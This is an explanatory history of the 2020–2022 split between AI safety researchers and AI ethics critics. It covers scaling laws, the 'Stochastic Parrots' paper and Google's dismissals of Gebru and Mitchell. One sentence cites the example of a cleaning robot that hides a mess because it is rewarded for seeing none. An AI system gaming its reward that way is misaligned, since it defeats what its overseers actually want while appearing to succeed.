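# Why AI safety researchers did not join the AI ethics critics of large language models, 2020–2022

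## The two groups and the rise of large language models

A large language model is a neural network that learns from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and can therefore produce text of its own. From 2020 companies made these models much larger, which worried two groups of researchers. The AI ethics critics opposed unchecked growth because of bias, working conditions, environmental harm and the concentration of power in a few firms. The AI safety community feared that advanced AI could escape human control or cause a catastrophe. "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper by a group of ethics critics, urged caution about ever-larger language models. Two of its authors, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, lost their posts at Google in the dispute over it. Many safety researchers also thought that AI was advancing too fast, but few took up the critics' cause, and people on both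 sides still disagree about why.

### Training, parameters and compute

Before training starts, software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model takes in a passage and assigns a probability to every token that might follow. The training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the token that does follow would get a slightly higher probability next time. It repeats this over billions of tokens. Nobody needs to label the text by hand, because it already contains the next token, so almost any writing on the web can serve as training material.

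The internal numbers are the model's parameters, and researchers usually measure a model's size by how many it has. They measure its error by its loss, which is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. A loss of 2.3 means the model typically gave the correct token about a one in ten chance. Perfect prediction would bring the loss to zero, but people do not write predictably enough for any model of human writing to reach that.

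Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) estimated it at about six operations per parameter per token, two to make the prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. GPT-3, the model that OpenAI described in May 2020, had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so its training took roughly 3 × 10²³ operations. A machine performing a million billion operations a second would need about ten years to perform that many.

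### What changed in 2020

Researchers already knew that bigger models tended to do better. In January 2020 Kaplan and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, put a formula to it. They trained models ranging from under a thousand parameters to 1.5 billion, on datasets of 22 million to 23 billion tokens. Loss fell along a smooth curve, a power law, as they raised the model's size, the amount of data or the compute, provided that the other two did not hold it back. The model's shape, such as how many layers it had, made little difference. For size, the curve they fitted was

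L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076, with N_c ≈ 8.8 × 10¹³

where L is the loss and N the number of parameters. Take GPT-2, OpenAI's model of 2019, with 1.5 billion parameters. The formula gives a loss of 2.30, or about one chance in ten for the right token. At GPT-3's 175 billion it gives 1.60, or about one chance in five. Both figures are idealised, since they assume plentiful data and training to the very end, but they show how the curve behaves. Each doubling in size multiplies the loss by 0.95. Halving the loss takes a model about 9,000 times larger.

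The returns diminish predictably, so a company could train small models, fit the curve and estimate what a far larger one would achieve before paying for it. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged that they had no theory to explain the curves. They also noted that their equations became inconsistent with one another at around a trillion parameters, give or take a factor of ten, so the trend had to break before that, and that a smooth fall in loss might hide sudden changes in what a model can do.

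In 2020, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al.) recommended using extra compute mainly to train larger models. A developer with ten times the compute should make the model about five times larger but train it on only twice the data. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann et al., 2022) later overturned this advice, concluding that model size and data should grow at the same rate. To test this, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model of 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens.

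*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) described OpenAI's GPT-3 as ten times larger than any earlier language model, excluding "sparse" models, which use only part of the network at a time. Loss, a measure of prediction error, continued to fall as a power law, with slight deviations, over a further hundredfold increase in compute. A change in how people could use the model drew more attention. Earlier systems usually needed further training on thousands of examples for each new task, but GPT-3 could often manage with a handful of examples included in the request and no further training. On LAMBADA, a test that asks for the last word of a passage, GPT-3 scored 86.4 percent this way; the previous best was 68 percent. Other researchers had recently cited small gains on this test to argue that adding more hardware and data "is not the path forward". Brown and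 colleagues replied that the path still looked promising.

GPT-3 also failed at things that people find easy. It did little better than chance at judging whether a word has the same sense in two sentences, and its longer texts drifted and contradicted themselves. Still, *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) summarises a workshop whose participants found it remarkable that GPT-3's abilities came merely from scaling up the model and its data. Several expected the trend to continue in much larger models. If they were right, progress towards more general AI now depended partly on money, and any firm with enough of it had a reason to keep building larger models.

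### The AI safety community

Safety researchers asked how to make an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend, which they call the alignment problem, and what might happen if a very capable system pursued something else. The worst possibilities, human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, are called existential risks. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui et al., 2026) traces the field's intellectual roots to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, and dates its consolidation to the mid-2010s. The field's institutions in 2020 included Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, and safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind.

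Much of the discussion of AI safety took place outside academic publishing, on websites such as LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. *AI safety* (Juric, Sandic and Brcic, 2020), which counted papers in the field up to 2019, noted that a considerable amount of interesting work appeared only in preprints, blogs and blog comments, and that MIRI had decided for security reasons not to publish most of its own work. An outsider who relied on journals and conference proceedings would have missed much of the discussion.

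Effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good, supplied much of AI safety's money and many of its recruits. Its members compare causes as different as malaria and pandemics by how much good an extra dollar or worker would do. Some are also longtermists, who hold that improving the far future is a key moral priority. Their case for working on AI risk rests mostly on arithmetic. Cutting the chance of human extinction by one in a million would save 8,000 lives in expectation if only the eight billion people now alive count. If everyone who might ever live counts too, the figure is far larger, and work on even an unlikely catastrophe can outrank work on a certain but smaller harm. Critics reject the weight this reasoning gives to speculative probabilities. Not every safety researcher belonged to the movement, and a person can also worry about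 AI catastrophe for ordinary reasons, such as wanting their children to survive it.

The largest funder was Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to effective altruism whose money came mainly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In 2017 it committed $30 million to OpenAI.

That grant suggests how close safety researchers were to the companies doing the scaling. Dario Amodei is the clearest example. He was a lead author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early research agenda for the field, and in 2020 he was an author of both the scaling-laws paper and the GPT-3 paper. Kaplan and colleagues thanked Paul Christiano and Chris Olah, two of Amodei's co-authors on the 2016 agenda, for discussions and comments on drafts, along with Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy. These acknowledgements show contact, but not whether the people thanked wanted larger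 models sooner. Still, a safety researcher who objected to scaling in 2020 would often have been objecting to the work of colleagues and friends.

### The AI ethics critics

Ethics researchers started from systems already in use and asked whom they harmed, who profited from them and who got to decide. A standard example was software that courts used to predict reoffending, which wrongly flagged Black defendants about twice as often as white ones. The field drew on computer science, law and the social study of technology, and gave particular weight to the experience of people affected by these systems. Its main conferences were FAccT (fairness, accountability and transparency) and AIES (AI, ethics and society), both first held in 2018. Its institutions included the AI Now Institute at New York University and the research group Data & Society.

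Universities, foundations such as Ford and MacArthur, and technology companies funded AI ethics research. The companies also employed some of the field's leading figures. Gebru and Mitchell co-led Google's Ethical AI team, so the ethics critics, like the safety researchers, had people inside a firm that was building large language models.

*Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) identifies moral outlook as one real difference between the groups. It describes safety research as mostly expressing a utilitarian concern for the greatest number of people, including future generations, and ethics research as giving priority to the people most burdened now. The paper, written after several years of open quarrelling, warns against treating either description as more than a tendency.

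### Friction before 2020

The quarrel began before GPT-3. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) had argued that a machine far more capable than people might destroy humanity in pursuit of some other goal, and Elon Musk, Bill Gates and Stephen Hawking had also issued warnings. In June 2016 Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft, published an article in the New York Times, *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem*, that called this worry "a distraction from the very real problems" of the day, including discrimination built into software for work, policing and the courts. She argued that affluent white men might see superintelligence as the biggest risk, but that "the threats are here" for people who already faced marginalisation or bias.

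Crawford made two claims, one about whose fears get a hearing and one about attention as a limited resource. Robert Hart (2017) answered the second in Undark's *When Artificial Intelligence Gets Too Clever by Half*. He wrote that critics had offered no evidence that concern about superintelligence drew effort away from present harms, and that it had probably done the reverse. His example was the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge, which studies AI's present and future effects and secured $13 million largely through the work of a sister centre on existential risk. One centre is weak evidence for a general claim, but it does show that work on existential risk could sometimes bring in money for research on AI's present effects. Hart said less about whose fears get a hearing, and that complaint persisted.

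By then people described the two sides' concerns as "near-term" and "long-term", and Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, wrote of "presentist" and "futurist" factions. "Near-term" and "long-term" were poor descriptions, because racial bias in software is likely to last for decades and a system that its operators cannot control might do serious damage within a few years. The terms also imply a judgement, since "near-term" can make a person sound short-sighted and "long-term" is flattering. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) argued in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* that researchers did have different priorities but that these terms failed to capture them. Prunkl worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, so the criticism came partly from inside the safety camp.

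The work of the two groups also overlapped considerably. In their 2016 agenda, Amodei and colleagues wrote that they "strongly support" work on fairness and privacy. Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 for bias and reported that 83 percent of the 388 occupations they tested were more likely to be followed by a male word than a female one. They also discussed the model's energy use. *The Problem with Intelligence*, which the philosopher Stephen Cave presented at the AIES conference in February 2020, connected fears of superintelligence with the history of intelligence testing and eugenics, a line of criticism that many ethics researchers would have recognised. The boundary between the two fields was also unsettled. Juric and colleagues classified AI ethics as a branch of AI safety, which few people at FAccT would have accepted.

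Members of each group also disagreed with one another. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (Amodei et al., 2016) argued that talk of superintelligence led to needless speculation. It focused instead on faults in ordinary machine learning, such as a cleaning robot that covers up a mess because it is rewarded for seeing none. MIRI's researchers continued to focus on superintelligence. Among the ethics researchers, some tried to measure and reduce bias from inside the companies, while others held that certain systems should not be built at all, usually citing facial recognition for the police.

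## What the 2021 "Stochastic Parrots" paper argued

People inside and outside Google wrote "Stochastic Parrots" together. According to Wired's account, which Language Log's *Stochastic parrots* quotes at length, Gebru asked Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, whether she had written anything on the ethics of the new language models. Bender had not, so they started a paper. Bender brought in a graduate student, Angelina McMillan-Major, and Gebru brought in Mitchell and three more members of her team. Bender (2021) credited all seven in *On the dangers of stochastic parrots*, a talk with the same title as the paper. The published version lists four names, including "Shmargaret Shmitchell", an obvious pseudonym for Mitchell.

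In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), Bender, Gebru and colleagues based their argument about the trend towards larger language models on other people's findings rather than new experiments. They illustrated the trend with a list of models. BERT, a Google model that they date to 2019, had 340 million parameters and was trained on 16 gigabytes of text. Switch-C, a Google model from 2021, had 1.57 trillion parameters and was trained on 745 gigabytes, an increase in two years to about 4,600 times as many parameters and 47 times as much text. They asked what burdens this growth imposed, who bore them and what other research the field was neglecting.

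### Energy, carbon and money

"Stochastic Parrots" took most of its environmental figures from a 2019 study by Emma Strubell and colleagues. The study estimated that training one model with neural architecture search, in which software tests many designs to find a good one, emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide. An average person is responsible for about five tonnes a year. An ordinary training run emitted far less. MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) reported Strubell's figure for BERT as 1,438 pounds, or about 0.65 tonnes, which is close to one passenger's return flight between New York and San Francisco. The estimate for neural architecture search is more than 400 times higher.

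Strubell's team also estimated the cost of improving English-to-German translation, using BLEU, a 100-point scale that compares a machine's output with human translations. An improvement of 0.1 points cost about $150,000 in computing. Few university departments can pay that, and Bender and colleagues argued that rising costs would determine who could do this research and which languages it would serve.

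"Stochastic Parrots" also argued that the environmental damage is unfairly distributed, because climate change hits poor and marginalised communities first, while the largest models mostly serve English speakers who can afford the products built on them. Its examples were the Maldives, much of which the sea may cover by 2100, and Sudan, where floods had recently affected 800,000 people. Nobody was building comparable models for Dhivehi or Sudanese Arabic. The paper did not accept renewable power as a full solution, because a data centre that buys green electricity leaves less of it for everyone else. This fairness argument does not depend on any particular estimate of emissions, although the unfairness is small if the emissions are small.

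Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, wrote to staff that the draft had "disregarded subsequent research showing much greater efficiencies" and had ignored recent work on reducing bias. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* reproduces his message. Whatever part this complaint played in Gebru's departure, it was also a scholarly criticism. After obtaining the draft, MIT Technology Review reported that it had 128 references and mentioned several efforts to make models smaller and cheaper, though the draft argued that these had not gone far enough. Bender said that she was open to adding more references. The published version discusses compressed models such as DistilBERT, which has about a fifth of the parameters of the BERT model it lists, and notes that producing them still takes a great deal of data and processing.

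Google's researchers turned out to be right about one number, the 284 tonnes attributed to the architecture search. In April 2021, a month after the conference, David Patterson, Dean and colleagues published *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*. Using Google's own records, they concluded that the search had emitted about 3.2 tonnes. Strubell's team had assumed typical hardware and an average American data centre, and had not realised that the search ran on a small stand-in for the full task. Outsiders could hardly have known this, and the correction came too late for Bender and colleagues to cite. But Patterson and colleagues also estimated that training GPT-3 had used 1,287 megawatt-hours of electricity and emitted 552 tonnes, nearly twice the figure they had corrected. Although 284 tonnes was wrong for the model in question, it was about right for the scale the field had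 reached by 2020.

A single training run the size of GPT-3's is now a tiny part of data centres' electricity use. The International Energy Agency, in *Energy and AI* (2025), estimated that the world's data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, roughly 1.5 percent of global electricity, and projected about 945 by 2030. Much of this has nothing to do with AI, since data centres also stream video, store photographs and run payrolls. In a December 2024 report, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that American data centres used 176 terawatt-hours in 2023, and that AI servers accounted for a little over 40 of these, up from less than 2 in 2017. The AI servers' share was about 31,000 times the electricity used to train GPT-3, though it covers many kinds of AI besides language models.

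Engineers reduced the energy needed for each calculation, as Dean expected, but companies ran so many more calculations that total energy use rose. Bender and colleagues had noted that running a model after release might use far more energy than training it. Judged only by the quantities involved, the environmental case was weak in 2021 and is considerably stronger now.

### Web text and documentation debt

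Bender and colleagues argued that even a dataset scraped from the whole web comes to favour some people at every step of its making. Young people and people in rich countries write more of the internet to begin with. Harassment then drives some users away. Bender and colleagues cited research on cases in which Twitter suspended people who had received death threats and left the senders' accounts alone. The software that collects pages follows links, so it tends to miss sites that few others link to, such as the blogs on which older people discuss age discrimination.

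OpenAI built the training data for GPT-2 from pages that Reddit users had linked to. In a 2016 survey, 67 percent of American Reddit users were men and 64 percent were aged 18 to 29. On Wikipedia, another common source, surveys found that only 8.8 to 15 percent of contributors were women or girls. OpenAI then filtered the much larger web collection for GPT-3 with a program that kept the pages most like GPT-2's data, so Reddit users' preferences also affected the selection of pages they had never linked to. The Reddit figures are indirect evidence of who wrote the training data, because they describe the site's users rather than the people who wrote the linked pages. The Wikipedia figures are more direct because they describe contributors.

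Filters meant to remove offensive material can make training data less representative. The dataset used to train Switch-C excluded any page containing one of about 400 "bad" words, most of them related to sex. This removed a lot of pornography, but also pages by and for gay and transgender people, who use some of the same words about themselves.

Bender and colleagues also worried that language models could fail to keep up with social change, a risk they called "value-lock". Social movements change how people talk. For example, Wikipedia's coverage of police shootings grew and improved as Black Lives Matter grew. A model trained before such a shift keeps the older language until someone pays to retrain it.

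"Stochastic Parrots" argued that testing a finished model for bias cannot make up for these problems. The tester has to know in advance which groups to check, and most tests start from American categories such as race and gender. Automatic tools are also unreliable. One widely used toxicity detector gave higher scores to sentences that merely named a marginalised group. Someone therefore has to know what went into the training data. Other researchers who examined GPT-2's training data found 272,000 documents from unreliable news sites and 63,000 from forums that Reddit had since banned.

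Bender and colleagues borrowed the term "documentation debt" from software engineering to describe what a team incurs when it assembles a dataset without recording its contents and the dataset is too large to document afterwards. They proposed that projects budget for documentation at the start and collect only as much data as that budget can cover. The nearest they came to answering the question in the paper's subtitle, "Can Language Models Be Too Big?", was that a dataset is too big when its makers can no longer say what it contains.

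### The octopus

The paper's name rests on an earlier argument about meaning. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, set out to show that a system trained only to predict text cannot learn what the text means. (NLU stands for natural language understanding.) They defined form as anything observable about language, such as marks on a page or sounds. Meaning they defined as a relation between form and something outside language:

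M ⊆ E × I

Here E is the set of expressions, I is the set of communicative intents, and M contains each pair (e, i) in which a speaker can use e to convey i. Understanding an expression means recovering i from e. A person who says "Open the window!" has an actual window in mind, but a language model's training data contains only the expressions, without the intents behind them.

They illustrated this with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English and has never seen either island, but is extremely good at spotting statistical patterns and learns to predict B's replies. One day O cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

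O manages small talk well because its replies mostly just have to sound right. Then A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks what B thinks of it. O does not know what a coconut or a rope is, but B used to answer similar messages with "Cool idea, great job!", so O sends that. A is satisfied because she assumes the reply came from somebody who understood her. Later, a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and begs for advice on making a weapon. O cannot use the patterns in past messages to help her, and if A survived, she would discover the deception. GPT-2 replied "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller gave it the bear emergency as a prompt.

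This story supports a claim of principle and a prediction about behaviour, which are easy to confuse. The claim of principle is that O has no link between the word "coconut" and coconuts. It follows almost directly from Bender and Koller's definition of meaning, so anyone who defines meaning differently can reject it. The prediction, which experiments can test, is that O's replies will eventually reveal that it lacks this link. Some might object that enough text could solve the problem. Bender and Koller replied that people constantly have new things to say, so O would have to memorise infinitely many responses. But O would not need to memorise them if it could work out roughly how ropes, sticks and bears behave from the text alone. The underlying disagreement is about how much of the world a system can reconstruct from descriptions of it.

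Bender and Koller's claim does not cover systems that also learn from photographs, or from data in which people have labelled how sentences relate. They accepted that a system might learn the meaning of computer code from a large collection of programs if the collection included tests pairing inputs with correct outputs and the system was designed to recognise those tests. They also considered software that learns to translate from separate collections of text in each language, with no matched examples. If it ever equalled ordinary translation software, they wrote, that might mean accurate translation does not require understanding. Good performance alone would therefore not have changed their minds about the principle.

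Bender and colleagues made this argument again in the 2021 paper. They described a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to how likely they are to occur together, without reference to meaning. They called it a stochastic parrot, where "stochastic" means governed by chance. Whether later models refute the description is a separate dispute, and it is harder to settle because people use the phrase for several different claims, as *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* points out.

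This argument also led Bender and colleagues to suspect that the field was wasting effort on beating tests of understanding with systems that did not understand, at the expense of other methods and of languages without vast amounts of text. About 26 percent of the papers they sampled from three leading language-research conferences since 2018 cited BERT. BERT had scored impressively on one test of reasoning, but its score fell to the level of guessing when other researchers added partly negated versions of the examples, so that particular words no longer revealed the answer.

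### The harms

People automatically read fluent text as though somebody meant it, picturing the writer and inferring what the writer intended. Text from a language model has no such writer, and often no person or company is prepared to answer for its claims. Bender and colleagues derived most of their list of harms from this mismatch.

A language model repeats the stereotypes in its training data, sometimes in small ways, such as treating "woman doctor" as the exception to "doctor", and it can also produce open abuse. This output directly harms readers in the targeted group and may confirm other readers' prejudices. Some of it ends up on the web, where it becomes training data for later models. If a company uses the model in a program that sorts documents or ranks search results, the bias affects decisions without anyone seeing the model's text.

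Other harms come from people with bad intentions. Researchers had shown that GPT-3 could write in the voice of a conspiracy theorist. An extremist group could use such text to fill a message board with apparent supporters and make a recruit feel less alone. Translation can cause harm without any bad intent, because a fluent mistake gives the reader no sign that anything is wrong. In 2017 Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's software translated his "good morning" into Hebrew as "attack them". That system was much smaller than the models the paper was about, and Bender and colleagues used the case to suggest what could happen when machines produce longer and more fluent passages. They also cited an experiment in which researchers used prompts to extract personal details from a model's training data.

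A reader could reject everything Bender and Koller wrote about meaning, including the octopus argument, and still accept nearly the whole list. A false or insulting passage does the same damage whether or not the machine that produced it understands anything, provided that people believe it and nobody takes responsibility for it.

### The critics of 2021

Several people who read the paper found it mild. Bio-IT World's *Google Wades Into Controversy with Dismissal of AI Ethicist Timnit Gebru* (2020) quotes Julien Cornebise of University College London, who had seen a draft and thought it very solid. Language Log described the final version as "bland and uncontroversial".

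The most useful criticism came from Yoav Goldberg, an Israeli computer scientist who works on language. His *A criticism of Stochastic Parrots* (2021) endorsed most of the paper's content and urged people to read it, but objected to its focus on model size. Small models also repeat stereotypes, learn from bad data and are hard to inspect. They can waste energy too, while Switch-C, by far the largest model the paper listed, was more efficient than some smaller ones. Goldberg feared that if the public came to believe size was the danger, people would treat small models as safe.

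Gebru answered that she and her coauthors had counted the size of the training data as part of a model's size. Goldberg replied that this did not help, because "Stochastic Parrots" had shown only that a large dataset does not guarantee variety or quality, not that it is worse than a small one of equal quality. He was right about that, but he gave too little weight to documentation debt, which does grow with the amount of data. He also went too far in writing that none of the paper's concerns was about model size, since the experiment on extracting personal details had found larger models easier to exploit than smaller ones. A commenter on his essay added that size hampers outside scrutiny, because researchers need expensive hardware to run the biggest models.

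Goldberg also had a political complaint. In his reading, Bender and colleagues wanted models to reflect the world as it should be, and presented this as though nobody could reasonably disagree. A historian studying old newspapers may want a model that keeps all their prejudices, and a program that detects abuse has to recognize abusive words. He preferred to deal with offensive output in each application rather than in the underlying model. Some readers answered that the paper describes what may go wrong if a company releases such text and does not dictate what every model must contain. Others objected that the web is not a neutral record of how people speak, so a model trained on it does not show language "as it is". Goldberg replied that he had never claimed it did, only that a model of Reddit should reflect Reddit. He conceded that existing models failed to do this, since they probably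 exaggerated what was common in their data and played down what was rare.

A later commenter on the same essay raised a harder problem for the proposal to use smaller, hand-picked datasets, which is that small samples can leave out small groups entirely. Fairness researchers often use a German credit dataset with 1,000 entries. Germany has about 60,000 Sorbs, a Slavic minority, in a population of more than 80 million, so a representative sample of 1,000 would include, on average, fewer than one. The commenter also pointed out that people who choose data by hand bring their own prejudices, as the history of social science shows. Bender and colleagues did want data collectors to seek out under-represented communities. Deliberately including more people from small groups would solve the sampling problem, but it would not remove the prejudices of the people choosing the data.

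Michael Lissack, who writes on management and cybernetics, was much harsher. He called the draft sloppy science and accused its authors of presenting advocacy as research, leaving their assumptions unstated and listing harms as if benefits did not matter. The paper was certainly advocacy, but the published version does not disguise that. When Goldberg made a similar point about assumptions, one reply was that papers written in the belief that bigger is better never have to declare it. Lissack's complaint about benefits has more force. In the published version, Bender and colleagues do discuss at some length how automatic captions help deaf people, but they argue that there are other ways to improve captions and that the largest models are too slow for live speech. They never weigh the benefits of large models as a whole against the costs, although they tell other researchers to do so.

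### Whether it was a call to slow down

In their conclusion, Bender and colleagues asked researchers to weigh the risks "while pursuing this research direction", which assumes that the work will continue. They did not propose a moratorium, a limit on the number of parameters or a law, though journalists and later commentators have often described the paper as a call to slow down. VentureBeat fairly summarized it in December 2020 as having "questioned the wisdom of building large language models".

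They did want the field to change course, however. In the passage on captions, they considered what people would lose if, "as we advocate, the field backs off from the path of ever larger LMs". The wording was deliberate, since Bender titled a slide in her talk that September "Risks of backing off from LLMs?". Their recommendations vary widely in how much they would have restrained developers. Nobody could enforce them, so the right-hand column below describes what would have happened if developers had followed them voluntarily.

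| Recommendation | Would it have slowed scaling? |
|---|---|
| Consider energy and money before starting, report both, and judge models on efficiency as well as accuracy | A little at most. Reporting takes hardly any time, and a firm that trains more cheaply can spend the savings on a larger model. |
| Choose data with care and collect only what the project can afford to document | Yes, probably more than any other item here. |
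| Publish what a model is for, how well it works and whom its mistakes could hurt | Hardly. This is little work compared with training the model. |
| Hold a "pre-mortem", in which the team imagines that the project has failed and works out why | Only when a team changed or dropped its plans as a result. |
| Consult the people whom a system will affect, including those who never use it, early in the design | Somewhat, and much more if those people could refuse. |
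| Move effort from topping leaderboards to understanding how models work, and to methods that need less data | Yes in universities. Companies could have carried on with their own staff and money. |
| Study the likely effects on society before building systems that convincingly imitate people | It would have delayed chatbots more than the training of the models behind them. |
| Consider watermarks for machine-written text, and regulation (Bender and colleagues only raised these as questions) | Watermarks would not. Regulation might, depending on the rules. |

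The rule on data would have been demanding for a model like GPT-3, which was trained on at least 570 gigabytes of text. Reading that much without a break would take a person about 700 years, at six characters to a word and 250 words a minute. A team can document a dataset without reading all of it, by sampling pages and recording where they came from, but a company that took the rule seriously would still have had to hire many more people or use much less text.

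In 2021 the documentation rule might not have looked like a tight limit on the size of models, because developers were still following the advice of Kaplan and colleagues to increase data more slowly than model size. Hoffmann and colleagues overturned that advice in 2022. If developers had accepted the rule, its limit on data would then also have limited how large a model was worth training, an effect that nobody involved had foreseen.

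Bender and colleagues wrote for language researchers, most of whom had no say in what Google or OpenAI trained next. They argued from harm to people living now and did not mention the loss of control that worried safety researchers. Someone at a safety organisation who wanted slower progress could have cited the paper or pressed a developer to adopt its rule on data, but the paper did not propose a halt that they could have supported.

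## The Google firings and how safety researchers responded

Bender and colleagues finished the paper by 7 October 2020, the submission deadline for the FAccT conference. Google's internal reviewers had cleared it for submission. While the conference's reviewers read it, the team sent it to more than 30 other people for comment. Gebru told MIT Technology Review that December that she had wanted it read by developers of large language models, researchers who studied bias in them, people who used them and people likely to disagree with the paper.

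Gebru's superiors knew what she was writing too. In *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru*, Wired journalist Simonite (2021) reports that she told Jeff Dean about it in October. Dean replied that it was not his area of expertise but that he would learn from reading it. Marian Croak, an engineering executive on a panel that reviewed sensitive technology, asked for a copy. One sign of trouble had come in September, when 40 employees met to discuss the future of large language models at Google. Two other teams working on "responsible AI" attended, but nobody had invited Gebru's team.

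### Gebru's exit

On Thursday 19 November Megan Kacholia, a vice-president in Google Research, told Gebru in a video meeting to withdraw the paper or take the Google authors' names off it. Gebru had until Friday 27 November, the day after Thanksgiving, to do so. Gebru recalls that Kacholia said product leaders and others had found the work unacceptable but was vague about why.

Kacholia gave Samy Bengio, Gebru's manager, a list of the paper's supposed faults and told him to read it aloud to Gebru but not to send it, which he did on Thanksgiving Day. According to Gebru's notes, the list contained no specific edits. The complaints were that the paper treated some topics "casually" and was too bleak, and that Google had engineered its own uses of language models to avoid the problems described. Gebru spent the holiday writing a six-page reply, which she called "Addressing Feedback from the Ether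 at Google" because she did not know whose objections she was answering. On Monday Kacholia wrote back asking her to confirm that she had withdrawn the paper or removed the names.

On Tuesday 1 December Gebru sent two emails. In the first, to Kacholia, she offered to take her name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more open process for future research. Otherwise she would leave, after taking time to make sure that her team could cope. The second went to a mailing list for women in Google Brain, the company's main AI laboratory. In it she accused Google of "silencing marginalized voices" and called its diversity programmes a waste of time.

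The next evening one of Gebru's staff messaged her: "You resigned??" Gebru then found an email from Kacholia in her personal inbox. Kacholia refused Gebru's conditions and wrote that "the end of your employment should happen faster than your email reflects". She added that parts of Gebru's message to the mailing list were inconsistent with what Google expected of a manager.

The conference accepted the paper on 22 December. The primary reviewers had finished before the story broke, so they judged the work without knowing about the dispute. Google still would not let its remaining employees put their names on the paper.

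### Mitchell's firing and the reorganisation

Mitchell, now the team's only leader, began to document what had happened to Gebru and urged people inside Google to apologise. According to Bloomberg's *Google Turmoil Exposes Cracks Long in Making for Top AI Watchdog* (2021), she drafted an apology for Dean to give. She also wrote a script to search her work email for notes on incidents she considered discriminatory. In January Google's security software flagged this, and the company locked her out of its systems.

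On 18 February Google announced that Croak would take charge of most of its teams working on responsible AI, including Mitchell's. The next day it fired Mitchell. Kahn (2021) reported in *Google fires another co-lead of its A.I. ethics research group* that Google's leaders acknowledged the same day that they should have handled Gebru's exit "with more sensitivity". They promised to consider progress on diversity when assessing executives. Research on sensitive or commercial subjects would now need more input from lawyers and product teams. Bengio resigned on 6 April and went to Apple.

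The two sides gave these accounts:

| Point in dispute | Gebru and Mitchell | Google |
|---|---|---|
| How Gebru left | Google fired her. She had not offered to resign. | She resigned by saying that she would leave if Google refused her conditions. |
| The paper | It had passed internal approval, and the managers who objected gave no specific edits. | It fell below the standard for publication, ignored relevant research and reached reviewers too late. |
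| Why Gebru's exit was immediate | Racism, sexism and censorship | Her email to the mailing list was unfit for a manager. |
| Why Mitchell lost her job | She had raised concerns about race and gender equity. | She had broken the code of conduct and security rules by removing confidential documents and other employees' private data. |

Gebru and Google hardly disagree about what her first email contained. She said she would leave at a later date if Google did not meet her conditions. Google then chose the date, cut off her access and cited a different email as its reason for acting at once. "Fired" omits her ultimatum, but it is closer to what happened on 2 December than "resigned", which omits Google's actions. Dean also complained that the paper was submitted late for review, but several researchers told Bloomberg that Google did not enforce that rule evenly at the time.

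Google's charge against Mitchell and her own explanation could both be true. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that she had been sending her correspondence with Gebru about discrimination to a personal account and other addresses. That may well have broken Google's rules, but the company also had an obvious interest in enforcing them against one of its most outspoken internal critics. Without a list of the files, outsiders cannot check whether she took anything more sensitive.

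It is still unclear who decided to block the paper. One employee who knew the review process told Simonite that resistance grew as research came closer to search and advertising, and Google was already using BERT in search. Others suspected a turf war with rival teams working on responsible AI. Google said managers had withheld details because they feared Gebru would spread them around the company.

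Gebru and Mitchell had been complaining since 2018 about harassment and about how women were treated in the research division. In 2020 they spent months negotiating with Waymo, Google's self-driving sister company, over a plan to study whether its cars detected pedestrians of every skin colour equally well. The language-model paper was therefore only one part of a dispute that was also about race, sex, harassment and who controlled research at Google. Outsiders who considered speaking up for Gebru had to decide which of these issues to address.

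### The petition and the protests

Signatories of an open letter called Gebru's dismissal "unprecedented research censorship" and "an act of retaliation", and demanded to know who had decided to block the paper. The day after her exit, VentureBeat counted over 230 Google employees and over 200 other people who had signed. By the following morning, there were nearly 800 employees and more than 1,100 others. By 15 December, MIT Technology Review reported, over 2,600 Google employees and 4,300 people from universities, industry and civil society had signed.

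Those figures count Google employees and outsiders separately but do not list anyone's field, so they cannot be used to determine how many safety researchers signed. It would be surprising if none of the 4,300 outsiders were safety researchers. But a signature would show only that a person objected to how Google had treated a researcher, not what they thought of large language models.

David Baker, a director who had been at Google for 16 years, resigned over Gebru's treatment. Luke Stark, a Canadian academic who studies AI's social effects, turned down a $60,000 Google grant, according to Simonite. FAccT's organisers dropped Google as a sponsor, and nine Democrats in Congress wrote to its chief executive, Sundar Pichai.

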